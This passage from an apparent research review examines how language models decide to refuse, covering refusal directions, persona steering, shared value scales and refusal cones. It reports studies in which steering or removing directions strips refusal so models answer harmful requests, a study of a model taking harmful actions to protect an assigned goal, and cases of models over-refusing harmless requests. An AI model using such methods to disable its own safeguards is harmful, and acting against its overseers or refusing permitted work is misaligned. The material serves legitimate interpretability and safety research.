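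Lee, Breck and Arditi looked for the features that feed the refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B. They defined $R$ as the reading along the refusal direction at layer 15 and asked how $R$ would change if they slightly altered the activations $x$ at layer 5. For an SAE feature with direction $d_i$, the answer is

$$RG_i = d_i \cdot \nabla_x R$$

A large positive value means that a little more of the feature would raise the refusal reading.

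One of their prompts was "Develop a strategy for hugging a person", which the model normally answers. The highest-scoring feature related to sexual content. When the researchers added it while the model processed the prompt, the model responded by refusing to generate sexually explicit material. A feature for infectious disease made it refuse a question about a laboratory experiment with bacteria. With a feature for scams added, it responded to a request to explain how to get a client to pay for a service by refusing to teach the user to scam people.

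These refusals resemble over-refusal and show how it could arise in the first stage. The model misinterprets a harmless request as a harmful one and refuses it, even if the later stages are not overly cautious. As a reader of the post objected, the reasons a model gives for refusing are often made up after the fact, but here they changed with the feature the researchers added.

Some features scored strongly negative, meaning they would lower the refusal reading. For the hugging prompt, these included features for social gestures, farewells and greetings. So the first stage involves a kind of weighing, but only of evidence about what the request means. A feature for farewells makes a hug look innocent, regardless of how much the user wants the advice. A contest between helpfulness and harmlessness would need a feature that lowered refusal because the answer was valuable. Lee, Breck and Arditi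 reported no such feature, though with three prompts they could easily have missed one. In the discussion below the post, one of them called the prompts "very cherry-picked" and said the method works for requests close to the border of refusal.

Sometimes the model declines by default. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, using a name they had made up, and the model declined to say. Features for being unable to answer seem to be active by default whenever the model is acting as an assistant. When the question is about Michael Jordan, known-answer features suppress them and the model says "Basketball". When the researchers activated the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named a sport, most often chess. Both this process and the refusal of harmful requests are sequences, but here the model declines unless something suppresses that default,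 whereas with harmful requests it helps unless it detects harm.

### From the signal to the words

The middle stage is harder to locate because the signal moves between tokens as well as layers. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) tested interventions at each layer and token position to see where they could trigger a refusal. The effect began in the early layers at the harmful word, peaked in the middle layers at the tokens immediately after it, and weakened at later positions. Many researchers read only the last token of the prompt, so they may see a weaker signal.

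In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) used prompts on harmful and politically censored topics to search for the components that connect detection to refusal. In Qwen3-8B, the detection signal forms at layers 15 and 16. One attention head at layer 17 attends to the sensitive word, and heads around layers 22 and 23 strengthen the signal towards refusal. Removing the layer-17 head weakened the contribution of five of the six later heads he tested. He found the same order in Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B, at different layers.

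The first head, which he calls a gate, is more like a weak trigger. Swapping its activation between sensitive and neutral prompts changed his measure of the gap between them by about 1%. Phi-4-mini still refused all 30 test prompts after he removed the corresponding head, and 18 after he intervened on 26 heads across several layers. The stages occur in order, but many components contribute to each.

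*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) describes a case where detection worked but a later stage failed. The paper studied Sarvam-30B, a model for English and Indian languages that refuses some harmful requests in English but answers the same requests in other languages. In the middle layers, the harmfulness direction was nearly the same in every language, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 between English and the other languages. The change in activations that accompanied refusal came much later and was almost perpendicular to the harmfulness direction.

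This complicates the explanation that models fail in less common languages because of mismatched generalization. Under that explanation, the harm signal should be mostly missing, but Sarvam-30B had the signal and still complied. The signal was weaker in the Indian languages, where the difference between harmful and harmless prompts was only about 60% to 67% as large as in English, so weak detection may explain part of the gap.

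The first stage also took time to affect the second. When Kompella and Mahajan added the harmfulness direction at layer 10 for a single step, the next few layers shifted toward refusal, but the effect had vanished by the output. When they added it at every token the model wrote, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, compared with about 13% for a random direction. It refused only 4% of harmless requests. The model seems to build up its refusal as it writes, whereas the simple three-stage account describes a single pass.

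In the final layer, however, they found two sets of components that appear to oppose each other. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, which replaces each MLP with many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token through a few of them. On requests that the model refused, the last layer's experts pushed towards refusal with an estimated strength of 9.5, and its attention heads pushed against it with a strength of 8.9. Halving the attention output made the model refuse 54% of the harmful requests it had answered. Qwen3-30B-A3B also had a similar opposing pair, and *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes a few attention heads that suppress refusal in reasoning models.

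So two opposing forces can act on the same request, even at the end of a sequence. But Kompella and Mahajan did not establish what the attention heads respond to. The heads could push the model towards helping, or they could weaken any strong prediction, like the heads in GPT-2 that suppressed copying whether or not the copied statement was true. Reducing the attention output further, to a quarter, restored refusal less often (37%) and made the model's text much worse. If the heads only opposed refusal, a larger reduction should have produced more refusals.

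### A persona that blocks refusal

The last stage may also depend on the character a model is playing. Zhong and Li (2026) argue in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* that this character determines whether the model's refusal signal reaches the reply. For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, they wrote eight system prompts that told the model to answer everything fully and eight that told it to be evasive. They subtracted the average activations under the evasive prompts from the average under the compliant ones to get a direction for a compliant persona. They added this direction at layer 20 while the model read 313 harmful requests. In some conditions they also added the refusal direction, or projected the persona direction out again. The table gives the percentage of requests each model refused.

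| Intervention | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Add persona at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Add persona, and refusal at layer 14 | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| Add persona, and refusal at layer 22 | 42.8% | 69.6% |
| Add persona, and refusal at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5% | 70.0% |
| Add persona, then remove it at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Add persona, then remove it at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
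| Add persona, then remove it at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Add persona, then remove a random direction at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |

In Llama, refusal recovered to 96.8% when the researchers removed the persona at layer 20, the same layer where they had added it. This recovery is the least informative because no later layer had processed the persona, so removing it mostly undid the intervention. Removing it at layer 22, after two layers had processed it, is a better test. Refusal still returned to 85.9%, so most of the persona's effect must come after that point. By layer 24, removing the persona restored only about half of the refusals.

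Removing a random direction at layer 22 did not restore refusal, which shows that projecting out a direction is not enough by itself. But this control is easy to pass, because a random direction in 4,096 dimensions captures almost none of any given activation. Removing it changes very little, while removing the persona direction takes out a large vector that the researchers had just added.

Zhong and Li explain the difference between early and late refusal signals by the layer where each enters. A signal from layer 14 passes through the layers where the persona acts, and the persona keeps it from reaching the reply. A signal from layer 22 enters after some of that interference. On this reading, a model under persona steering still computes that it should refuse, but does not express that result in its reply.

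However, adding the refusal direction early interfered with refusal even when the persona was gone. In Llama, removing the persona at layer 22 restored refusal to 85.9%, but only to 31.9% if the researchers had also added the refusal direction at layer 14. When both the early signal and the persona were present, one automated judge labelled 98.1% of the replies unsafe, but another, which scored how much harmful information they contained from 0 to 3, gave them an average of 0.01. Zhong and Li acknowledge that early addition may cause a separate failure, and they base their argument on removing the persona instead.

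A simpler explanation would be that the persona direction is just the refusal direction reversed, so that adding one subtracts the other. The geometry counts against this. In Llama the two directions have a cosine of −0.18 at layer 20, whereas exact opposites would have a cosine of −1. Adding a persona vector of length $L$ changes the refusal reading by

$$L \cos\theta = -0.18\,L$$

If the refusal reading were 5 and the added vector had length 10 (both invented numbers), the reading would fall only to 3.2. Most of the persona vector lies outside the refusal direction, so if adding it stops the model from refusing, it must do so mainly by some means other than lowering the refusal reading.

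The cosine of −0.18 between the persona and refusal directions rules out that they are simply opposites, but cancellation could still contribute. Adding a persona vector of length 30 would lower the reading along the refusal direction by 5.4 and erase the signal completely. Zhong and Li note that the persona direction has a component that opposes refusal, and the cosine is well beyond what they found for random directions. They could test for cancellation by removing that component from the persona vector before adding it. If refusal still collapsed, cancellation could not be the cause.

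The persona also did not turn most refusals into harmful answers. In Llama, 42.2% of the steered replies were harmful and 1.6% were refusals. Zhong and Li call the remaining 56.2% degenerate, meaning that they contained no standard refusal phrase and neither of two automated judges found them harmful. The researchers describe such replies as typically incoherent or off-topic. The refusal rate alone would therefore make it look as if the model now complied with almost everything, while the average harmfulness score alone, 0.07 out of 1, would make it look as if the model was still mostly safe.

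This doesn't fit well with the idea that a model answers whenever something blocks refusal. The steering may have damaged the model, although its replies to all 50 harmless test prompts stayed coherent under the same steering. Another explanation is that the category includes sensible replies, since 25.9% of Qwen's replies fell into it without steering, and a normal model is unlikely to produce nonsense that often. Some of these replies may have been cautious answers or refusals in unusual words. If so, the model could still avoid causing harm without its standard refusal, much as Claude did when it warned about bleach and ammonia.

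### A stage or a rival

Zhong and Li describe the persona as a gate at the end of the sequence. But they derived their persona direction from system prompts that told the model withholding facts is a disservice and hedging is a failure of helpfulness. The opposite prompts told it to refuse, lecture the user and treat every question as dangerous. A supporter of the competing-drives view could fairly call the resulting direction a drive to help, measured against a drive to withhold.

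The partial recoveries in Llama also look more like a contest between the refusal signal and the persona vector than a strict gate. Adding the refusal signal at one layer raised refusal from 1.6% to 42.8%, and adding it at two raised it to 65.5%. A closed gate should have blocked the extra signal at layer 22 as well, because the persona vector stays in the residual stream after layer 20. Qwen was already back at its normal refusal rate after the first addition, so its results can't confirm the pattern.

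Varying the persona's strength across mild and severe requests would settle the matter. If the persona competes with the request's harmfulness, a more dangerous request should need a stronger persona before the model stops refusing, whereas if the persona is a gate, the same strength should work for both. Zhong and Li used one strength throughout, so their results can't show which happens. They also introduced the persona themselves. For it to be part of how the model normally decides, its natural level would have to vary between ordinary requests and help predict which ones the model refuses.

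Other research uses "persona" more broadly, and in that sense a persona doesn't look like a rival to harmlessness. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, play 275 roles, from editor to jester. They averaged the activations for each role, then subtracted the mean of those averages from the average for the models' normal behaviour. The resulting direction, the Assistant Axis, measures how closely a model is acting like its usual assistant self.

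Steering towards the assistant end made the models more helpful and more harmless, and steering away made them more willing to take on other identities. Conversations can also move a model away from the assistant end. Llama 3.3 70B moved this way as it talked with a simulated user in distress, and it eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Lu and colleagues reduced such failures with activation capping, which clamps the reading along the axis only when it leaves its normal range.

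The compliant persona is almost perpendicular to the Assistant Axis, with a cosine of 0.10 in Llama-3.1-8B, so a model can become far more compliant while hardly moving away from its usual character. This persona makes the model answer even when doing so is unsafe, as a drive competing with safety would. A model that drifts away from its usual character along the Assistant Axis instead becomes both less helpful and less harmless, because both traits belong to that character.

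## The view that values share one priority scale

The compliant persona and the Assistant Axis are both single directions that affect several values at once. In a third account, one such direction determines the outcome of every conflict between values. Each value has a loading, a number that gives its position on a common scale, and the difference between two loadings predicts which value will prevail in the reply. A model would then treat the wasp nest request much like a request for a glowing review of a café the user has never visited, although one concerns injury and the other honesty.

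### Priorities as a graph

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?*, describe priorities purely in terms of behaviour. They draw a graph in which every value or instruction is a node. An arrow runs from $A_1$ to $A_2$ if the model, in context $C$, favours $A_1$ when it has to choose:

$$M(D, A_1, C) > M(D, A_2, C)$$

Here $D$ is the model's decision and $M$ measures how strongly the decision favours a value. They don't define $M$ further (it could be a log-probability, for example) and report no experiments.

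The arrows depend on the context. A creative writer may want imagination to come before factual accuracy, while a researcher will usually want the reverse. The arrows can also form a loop, with $A_1$ above $A_2$, $A_2$ above $A_3$, and $A_3$ above $A_1$. No single scale can represent a loop, because $A_1$ would have to rank above itself. The single-scale account therefore works only if loops are rare within any one context.

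Early evidence suggested that a model's values do share one priority scale. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible states of the world. Preference loops, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, became rarer as models grew. In the largest models, they made up less than 1% of the sampled triples. Probes could also predict an outcome's place in a model's ranking from the model's activations.

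Models rank moral values less consistently. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok, which of two moral violations was worse. Of 60 sets of choices, 36 fitted a single ranking, and only 8 did so decisively. In 26 of 30 comparisons, swapping the order of the two options changed the ranking or how the choices failed to form one. When the researchers averaged each model's choices, four of the five models appeared to have a stable ranking, but the averaged ranking matched none of the individual sets. Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over the order of the options, which may account for some of the coherence they found.

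Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) report in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that random error around one true ranking doesn't explain the loops either. In tests of seven open models, a mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better than one ranking did, with exceptions such as Gemma 4 31B, which needed only one for moral dilemmas. Assigned roles also affect which values a model expresses. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) told ten models to argue for or against a value, and the replies moved in the assigned direction for 93 of 100 combinations of model and value.

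A fixed ranking of values therefore describes these models poorly. The values could still share one scale if the model's position on it changes from request to request.

### Building the scale

Che and Wu tested a scale of this kind, which they call Constitutional Value Potentials. They start from the residual stream $h$, standardize it to get $\tilde h$, and project it onto a small set of shared axes $A$. Each value $i$ then has a potential:

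$$z = A\tilde h, \qquad P_i = \lambda_i^{\mathsf T} z$$

The loading $\lambda_i$ belongs to the value and stays the same for every request, while $z$ depends on the request and the reply. The priority margin between two values is the difference between their potentials:

$$m_{ij} = P_i - P_j = (\lambda_i - \lambda_j)^{\mathsf T} A\tilde h$$

A positive margin predicts that the reply will favour value $i$, and a negative one predicts value $j$. For any single activation, $m_{ij} + m_{jk} = m_{ik}$, so the predicted preferences cannot form a loop in which $i$ beats $j$, $j$ beats $k$ and $k$ beats $i$. Loops can still appear across several requests, because each request produces its own activation.

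Che and Wu fit the scale in three steps:

1. For each pair of values, they train a linear probe to predict the judged outcome from the activations. They scale the probe's direction to length one and call it $w_{ij}$.
2. They collect these directions and use singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding what a set of vectors has in common, to extract the shared axes. In their main tests they keep only one axis.
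3. They choose the loadings so that the differences between them match the directions as closely as possible, by minimizing

$$\sum_{(i,j)} \left\lVert A w_{ij} - (\lambda_i - \lambda_j) \right\rVert^2 \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_i \lambda_i = 0$$

With one axis, $A w_{ij}$ is the cosine between a pair's direction and that axis. Suppose it is 0.5 for harmlessness against helpfulness and 0.4 for honesty against helpfulness (both invented numbers). The loadings that fit are 0.2 for harmlessness, 0.1 for honesty and −0.3 for helpfulness. Even if nobody has labelled any conflicts between harmlessness and honesty, the loadings give a readout of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 for that pair, so the margin is $0.1z$. If a researcher then measured the pair directly and got 0.4, the single-scale view would be false for this model, because 0.4 + 0.4 is not 0.5 and no three loadings could fit all three measurements.

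The table gives the margins for two possible readings on the axis.

| Margin | $z = 2$ | $z = -2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness over helpfulness | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Honesty over helpfulness | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Harmlessness over honesty | 0.2 | −0.2 |

When $z$ changes sign, the order of the three priorities reverses. Honesty stays in the middle, so no request could make the model rank it first. A second axis would remove this restriction.

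Che and Wu centred the activations separately for each pair of values and each instruction, so a positive reading means that a reply favours the first value more than usual for that kind of conflict. They tested whether the scale puts replies in the right order, but did not test whether the margins for two pairs add up to the margin for a third pair.

### Results on unseen conflicts

Che and Wu wrote 259 requests covering ten pairs drawn from ten values. Nine of the pairs set a value such as privacy or fairness against either helpfulness or the user's autonomy. They later added 120 requests for six pairs of protective values, such as fairness against privacy. They tested five models: Mistral-7B, Phi-4 and three sizes of Qwen2.5. Another model, Kimi K2.6, scored each reply on the two values, and the researchers kept the replies whose two scores differed by at least 15 points.

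They left out one pair of values at a time, built the axis and loadings from other pairs, and used the composed readout to rank replies to the missing pair. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a reply favouring one value gets a higher reading than a reply favouring the other, which is 0.5 for guessing. They compared only replies written under the same instruction, so detecting which instruction the model had received could not raise the score. The average AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.81, depending on the model.

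Replies to quite different conflicts therefore vary along a partly shared axis. But Che and Wu averaged the activations over the whole reply, and the reply itself favours one value or the other, so the readout may be detecting what the model wrote rather than how it resolved the conflict.

A second test used the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The axis still came from other pairs, but Che and Wu used labelled replies from the target pair to set how the readout used it. For three pairs in the Qwen models, AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.88, compared with 0.68 to 0.70 for a classifier that saw only the text. The test pooled replies written under opposite instructions, and knowing the instruction alone gave an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.72, so the text classifier had learned almost nothing beyond the instruction.

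The fairest comparison uses requests with no such instruction, where readouts trained on the instructed replies scored 0.73 to 0.79 and the text classifier scored 0.47 to 0.54, about the same as guessing. The text classifier was a weak baseline because it only counted words and word pairs, and a classifier that used the meaning of the requests might have done much better. Still, the activations held usable information about the outcome before the reply began.

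In Mistral at least, the axis must reflect differences between answers, such as how much of the task the model does, and not only refusal. The judge marked only 5 of Mistral's 15,160 replies as refusals, yet Che and Wu could still use the readout to identify which value a reply favoured. The evidence from Qwen2.5-7B is weaker. There the axis had a cosine of 0.3 to 0.5 with the refusal direction, and most of the predictive signal survived when Che and Wu removed that direction. Removing a direction with cosine $c$ leaves $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ of a vector's length, here 87% to 95%, so most of the axis was bound to remain, but the result also shows that the remaining part carries most of the signal.

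Steering along the axis can also change behaviour. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering along composed directions shifted replies far more on average than steering along random ones. Che and Wu also steered each of the ten original pairs with the directions fitted to the other nine. In 86% of these 90 combinations, the balance moved by more than 10 points in the intended direction. The effect varied widely between conflicts. Directions fitted to the pair itself produced a swing of 71.3 points for harmlessness against helpfulness, but only 14.9 for honesty against wellbeing.

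The scale worked worst between protective values. The nine original pairs involving helpfulness or autonomy had cosines of 0.33 to 0.65 with the shared axis, while the other seven had absolute cosines of 0 to 0.32. For fairness against privacy, Che and Wu repeatedly resampled the requests and checked whether the composed direction pointed the right way. In three of the five models, it did so in 39% to 56% of the samples, which is about what chance would produce.

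Part of the problem was that privacy appeared only once in the original ten pairs, against autonomy, so its loading depended on a single comparison. The scale built from those pairs put honesty and privacy in the wrong order in 88% of samples from Qwen2.5-14B, and adding pairs improved this. But more data can't help if a conflict hardly varies along the axis, as with fairness and privacy in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral. In the Qwen models, the judge also rated only 46% of replies to the six added pairs as clearly favouring one value, compared with 81% for the original ten.

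### Two signals or one disposition

The formulas give helpfulness and harmlessness separate potentials, but with one axis both are multiples of the same number. In the worked example they are $-0.3z$ and $0.2z$, so steering can't raise one without lowering the other. This violates the third condition for literal competition, that each signal can move on its own. The model would have a single disposition, ranging from protecting people to doing what the user asks, rather than two drives.

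Che and Wu's labels could hardly have revealed two separate signals, so their finding that a second axis changed AUROC by at most 0.017 gives only weak support for a single disposition. Each label is one value's score minus the other's. If a complete and careful reply to the wasp request scored 80 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and a useless one scored 10 on both, each label would be zero and the researchers would discard both replies as undecided. A probe trained on this difference will find a direction for it, whether or not the model also represents each value separately. A better test would be to train one probe on the helpfulness scores and another on the harmlessness scores, then check whether steering along one leaves the other unchanged.

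The choice of pairs could also have produced a common axis. Suppose that every value had its own signal, with a direction $e_i$ of length one perpendicular to all the others. The directions for harmlessness against helpfulness and honesty against helpfulness would still have a cosine of

$$\frac{(e_{\text{harm}} - e_{\text{help}})\cdot(e_{\text{honest}} - e_{\text{help}})}{\sqrt2\,\sqrt2} = \frac12$$

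because both contain the helpfulness signal. Six of the original ten pairs involve helpfulness, so a shared axis would appear even in a model with ten independent signals. It would say little about conflicts between protective values, which is roughly what Che and Wu found.

However, the steering results are evidence against complete independence. Only 42 of the 90 combinations of a steering direction with another pair of values had a value in common. Since about 77 combinations worked, at least 35 of the 48 with no value in common must have worked. One plausible reason is that respecting a user's autonomy and being helpful often both mean doing what the user asks.

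Two options can also compete on a single axis if the model compares values at different tokens. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B choose between two tasks and trained a probe to predict its preferences from activations. When they added the probe's direction to the first task's tokens and subtracted it from the second's, the model picked the first task about 99% of the time. Reversing the signs lowered this to about 1%. The method worked about as well when one task was harmful and the other harmless, and random directions had no effect. When both tasks were harmless, lowering the value at just one task's tokens was enough to control the choice.

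In this experiment, the tasks compete on one scale, where each has its own reading and a researcher can change one reading without changing the other. The wasp request, however, doesn't list "give the steps" and "recommend a professional" as options, and the experiment can't show whether the model would represent them separately. The scale also depended on the model's character. The probe rated harmful tasks below harmless ones by default, but rated them higher when a prompt told the model to play an evil persona.

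More evidence for weighing comes from behaviour. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, studied conflicts in which Qwen2.5-32B could protect a goal only by doing something harmful. They first had the model compare 14 goals with one another and 18 harms with one another, which gave each goal a score for importance, $G$, and each harm a score for severity, $H$. They then paired every goal with every harm and fitted the logit difference between the harmful choice and refusal as

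$$D \approx \alpha + \beta_G G - \beta_H H$$

The two scores together explained 56% of the variation in conflicts left out of the fit, compared with 23% for goals alone and 30% for harms alone. Letting the effect of a goal depend on the harm raised the combined figure only to 59%. A more important goal moved the logits towards the harmful choice by about the same amount whatever the harm, as it would in a contest. In a strict gate, the importance of the goal would stop mattering once the harm was severe enough.

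This kind of test can distinguish a contest from a gate, but it covers one model that had to answer with a single token. An assigned goal also differs from a user's need for help, and Jaipersaud and Creager inferred both quantities from the model's answers without looking for them in its activations. A model could weigh two separate quantities in its earlier layers and write only the result along Che and Wu's axis. In that case, the "single disposition" would be the output of a contest.

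Che and Wu's results also depend on requests they wrote themselves and on one model judge, Kimi K2.6. The judge gave the same verdict on 98.6% of 1,000 replies when they changed its scoring instructions, which shows only that it was consistent. Zhang and colleagues had people check a different model judge, GPT-4o, and it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another, so model judges can do reasonably well on questions of this kind. But a judge that automatically treats caution as unhelpful would be a particular problem for the shared-scale view, because it would create a common axis in the labels even if the model had none. Requests written to force a conflict may also make the two values look more opposed than they are in ordinary conversations.

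### Conflicts between the system prompt and the user

In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied conflicts that a simple program can check, so they didn't need a judge. They put one instruction in the system prompt, where developers set rules for a model, and a contradictory one in the user's message. For example, the developer might ask for JSON, a data format, while the user asks for plain prose. They wrote 41 conflicts about format, wording and style, and none about safety.

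The eight models tested followed the system prompt in 10% to 96% of cases. Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest rate, and it followed an instruction less often when it was in the system prompt than when both instructions came from the user. Yet a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted whether a model would follow the system or the user with a balanced accuracy (the average over the two outcomes) of 0.97. A classifier given only the type of conflict, the style of each message and which instruction came from which side reached 0.80.

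The real advantage of the activations is probably smaller than 17 points. The simpler classifier adds up a separate effect for each fact it is given. It can't learn that a model produces prose rather than JSON regardless of who asks for which, because that depends on the combination of the conflict and who gave which instruction. A classifier that could combine these facts would be a harder test of the activations' advantage.

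In two further models, Balp-Straffon and colleagues found little sign of a scale shared across conflicts. They trained probes on one category, such as formatting, and tested them on others. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy averaged 0.68 within a category and 0.50, the same as guessing, between categories. In gpt-oss-20b the figures were 0.65 and 0.56. Che and Wu's axis transferred much better, perhaps because most of their conflicts were between some form of caution and doing what the user asked, while tone and list format have no such theme in common.

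Steering gave a more favourable result. In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers trained a probe for each of four conflicts and averaged the four directions. Adding the average at layer 12 raised the rate at which the model followed the system prompt from 0.132 to 0.530, counting only replies that were still proper text. At a lower strength, the average reached 0.395, while the individual directions reached 0.11 to 0.26. The four conflicts might share a component that averaging brings out. But the researchers tested the average on the same four conflicts, so it may have worked only because it contained part of each direction. Steering a fifth conflict with the average would show which explanation is right. The researchers also compared the average only with other fitted directions, not with random ones.

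The direction that best separated the two outcomes worked poorly for steering, raising compliance with the system prompt only to 0.156 and causing refusals and repetition. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found a similar mismatch for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In Llama-3.1-8B, three standard ways of fitting a probe produced directions that all predicted the outcome well but were mostly close to perpendicular to one another. Accurately predicting the outcome of a conflict, whether from the priority margin or another readout, therefore doesn't identify a unique direction along which the model settles it.

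Balp-Straffon and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to safety. Researchers could test this with the wasp request, because a system prompt can favour either caution or helpfulness. Following a system prompt that forbids advice on removing nests leads to the same reply as being cautious, while following one that requires full instructions for every household task leads to the opposite reply. If a model settles both kinds of conflict along one scale of caution, steering it towards following the system prompt should make it more cautious in both cases. If it has a separate signal for authority, the same steering should make it give the user the steps in the second case.

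## The view that refusal has many mechanisms

A model could decline the wasp nest request on the grounds that a fall from the ladder is too dangerous, that the job needs a professional, or that it can't judge a nest it hasn't seen. The three accounts so far assume that such reasons are combined in one place, through a contest, a refusal signal or a shared scale. In a fourth account, refusal is a group of related behaviours that many overlapping components produce, and there is no single place where the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness is settled.

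### A cone of refusal directions

A difference in means yields one refusal direction, but others may work as well. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues searched for them in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), starting from a random vector and adjusting it step by step. They adjusted it so that adding it would make the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it would make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones.

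They then looked for whole regions of such directions. Given perpendicular vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ of length one, the cone

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

contains every mixture of them without negative weights. In two dimensions it is a quarter of the plane, so $0.6b_1 + 0.8b_2$ lies inside it and $0.6b_1 - 0.8b_2$ lies outside. In a refusal cone, every direction inside should control refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues tested 256 directions from each cone and found refusal cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tried. The more dimensions a cone had, the more of its directions worked poorly, especially in small models.

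A cone with several dimensions doesn't prove that there are several mechanisms. If $r$ and $v$ are perpendicular, removing $v$ from an activation leaves its component along $r$ unchanged at that layer, but later layers can still connect the two. Suppose an activation has a component of 3 along $v$ and 2 along $r$, and the next MLP adds the size of the $v$ component to the $r$ component. The $r$ component normally rises to 5, but with $v$ removed it stays at 2. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing either of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in later layers.

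They therefore proposed a stricter test. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are representationally independent if, at every layer $l$ under study,

$$\cos(x^{(l)}, \lambda) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{\text{without }\mu}, \lambda) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(x^{(l)}, \mu) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{\text{without }\lambda}, \mu)$$

where $x^{(l)}_{\text{without }\mu}$ is the activation when the researcher removes $\mu$ throughout the model. By penalizing violations during the search, they found several directions that barely affected one another. Removing any one of them produced more harmful answers than removing a random vector, though each new direction worked less well than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more together worked better than removing the difference-in-means direction. Removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no such gain.

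This is good evidence that refusal draws on more than one signal. But the search used the same target replies for every direction, a limitation that Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge. They had generated the refusals and harmful answers among those replies by steering with the difference-in-means direction, so the search may have found several ways to imitate that one intervention. Signals that don't affect each other could also add up to a single refusal score in a later layer. Removing several would then lower the score more than removing one.

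### Eleven kinds of refusal

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) assembled eleven sets of requests that a model should decline, grouped by the reason for refusing. Some sets involve hate speech, crimes or professional advice. Others ask for something the model can't do, leave out necessary information, or treat the model as a person ("Why did you hit me?"). For each set, they computed a difference in means between refused requests and harmless requests that the model answered.

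In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for crime and hate speech had a cosine of 0.92, while a general safety direction and the direction for incomplete requests had a cosine of 0.13. Directions from different samples of the same kind of request had average cosines above 0.95, so the differences between kinds are not just noise. Many pairs had cosines between 0.4 and 0.6, but this moderate similarity could come from the method, because ten of the eleven sets shared a pool of harmless prompts. As with Che and Wu's pairs that all contained helpfulness, subtracting the same vector from unrelated ones can produce a cosine of about 0.5.

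Joad and colleagues then steered the model along each direction on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. Without steering, the model had refused half of each group. The table shows the range across all eleven directions in Gemma.

| Steering strength | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89–97% | 20–29% |
| 30 | 91–99% | 38–82% |
| 60 | 94–100% | 47–100% |
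| 100 | 98–100% | 88–100% |

At strength 30 the directions differ widely in over-refusal, mainly because some act more strongly than others. Nine of the eleven give over-refusal between 56% and 71% at one of two strengths, 30 or 60, and at that strength the model refuses 95% to 100% of the harmful requests. Joad and colleagues conclude that every direction has the same effect, making the model refuse more requests of every kind.

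The test could show little difference between the directions, however, because Gemma already refused nearly all the harmful requests at the lowest steering strength. Weak steering also seems to have lowered over-refusal from the 50% built into the test to between 20% and 29%, which could not happen if steering only made refusal more likely.

The directions differed more clearly in how the model refused. When the researchers steered Gemma along the direction for requests that treat it as a person, it refused harmful requests by citing its limits as an AI. When steered along the direction for crime, it mostly cited harm or ethics. In the wasp example, one direction might make the model say it can't climb a ladder, and another might make it say the user could get hurt. The pattern was less consistent in Llama and Qwen, where the direction for treating the model as a person more often led to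 an ordinary safety refusal.

Removing the directions gave less clear results. In Gemma, removing the direction for professional advice stopped none of 227 refusals, and removing nine of the other ten stopped less than 4% each. These directions could cause refusal but were not necessary for it, as we would expect if several mechanisms could each produce refusal. But one of these directions came from a dataset called WildGuardMix, and removing another that came from a different selection of prompts in the same dataset stopped 76% of refusals. The results depend so much on the choice of prompts that when removing a direction stops few refusals, this is weak evidence about the number of mechanisms.

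In Joad and colleagues' detailed results, removing a direction built from equal numbers of requests from all eleven sets stopped 27% to 46% of refusals on average, depending on the model and the number of requests. They also report that removing a direction built from all eleven sets stopped 70% to 87% of refusals in three models, which would suggest a large shared component, but their detailed results list those figures under directions built in other ways.

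They also argue for several mechanisms because many refusals remained after they removed a general safety direction. Gemma then refused at most 15% of the requests in any safety-related set, but it still declined 34% to 45% in the sets of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond its abilities. Some of these refusals were bound to remain, because even a model with no refusal mechanism has to reply that the recording is missing if a user asks for a transcript and attaches nothing.

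### A shared core with specialised features

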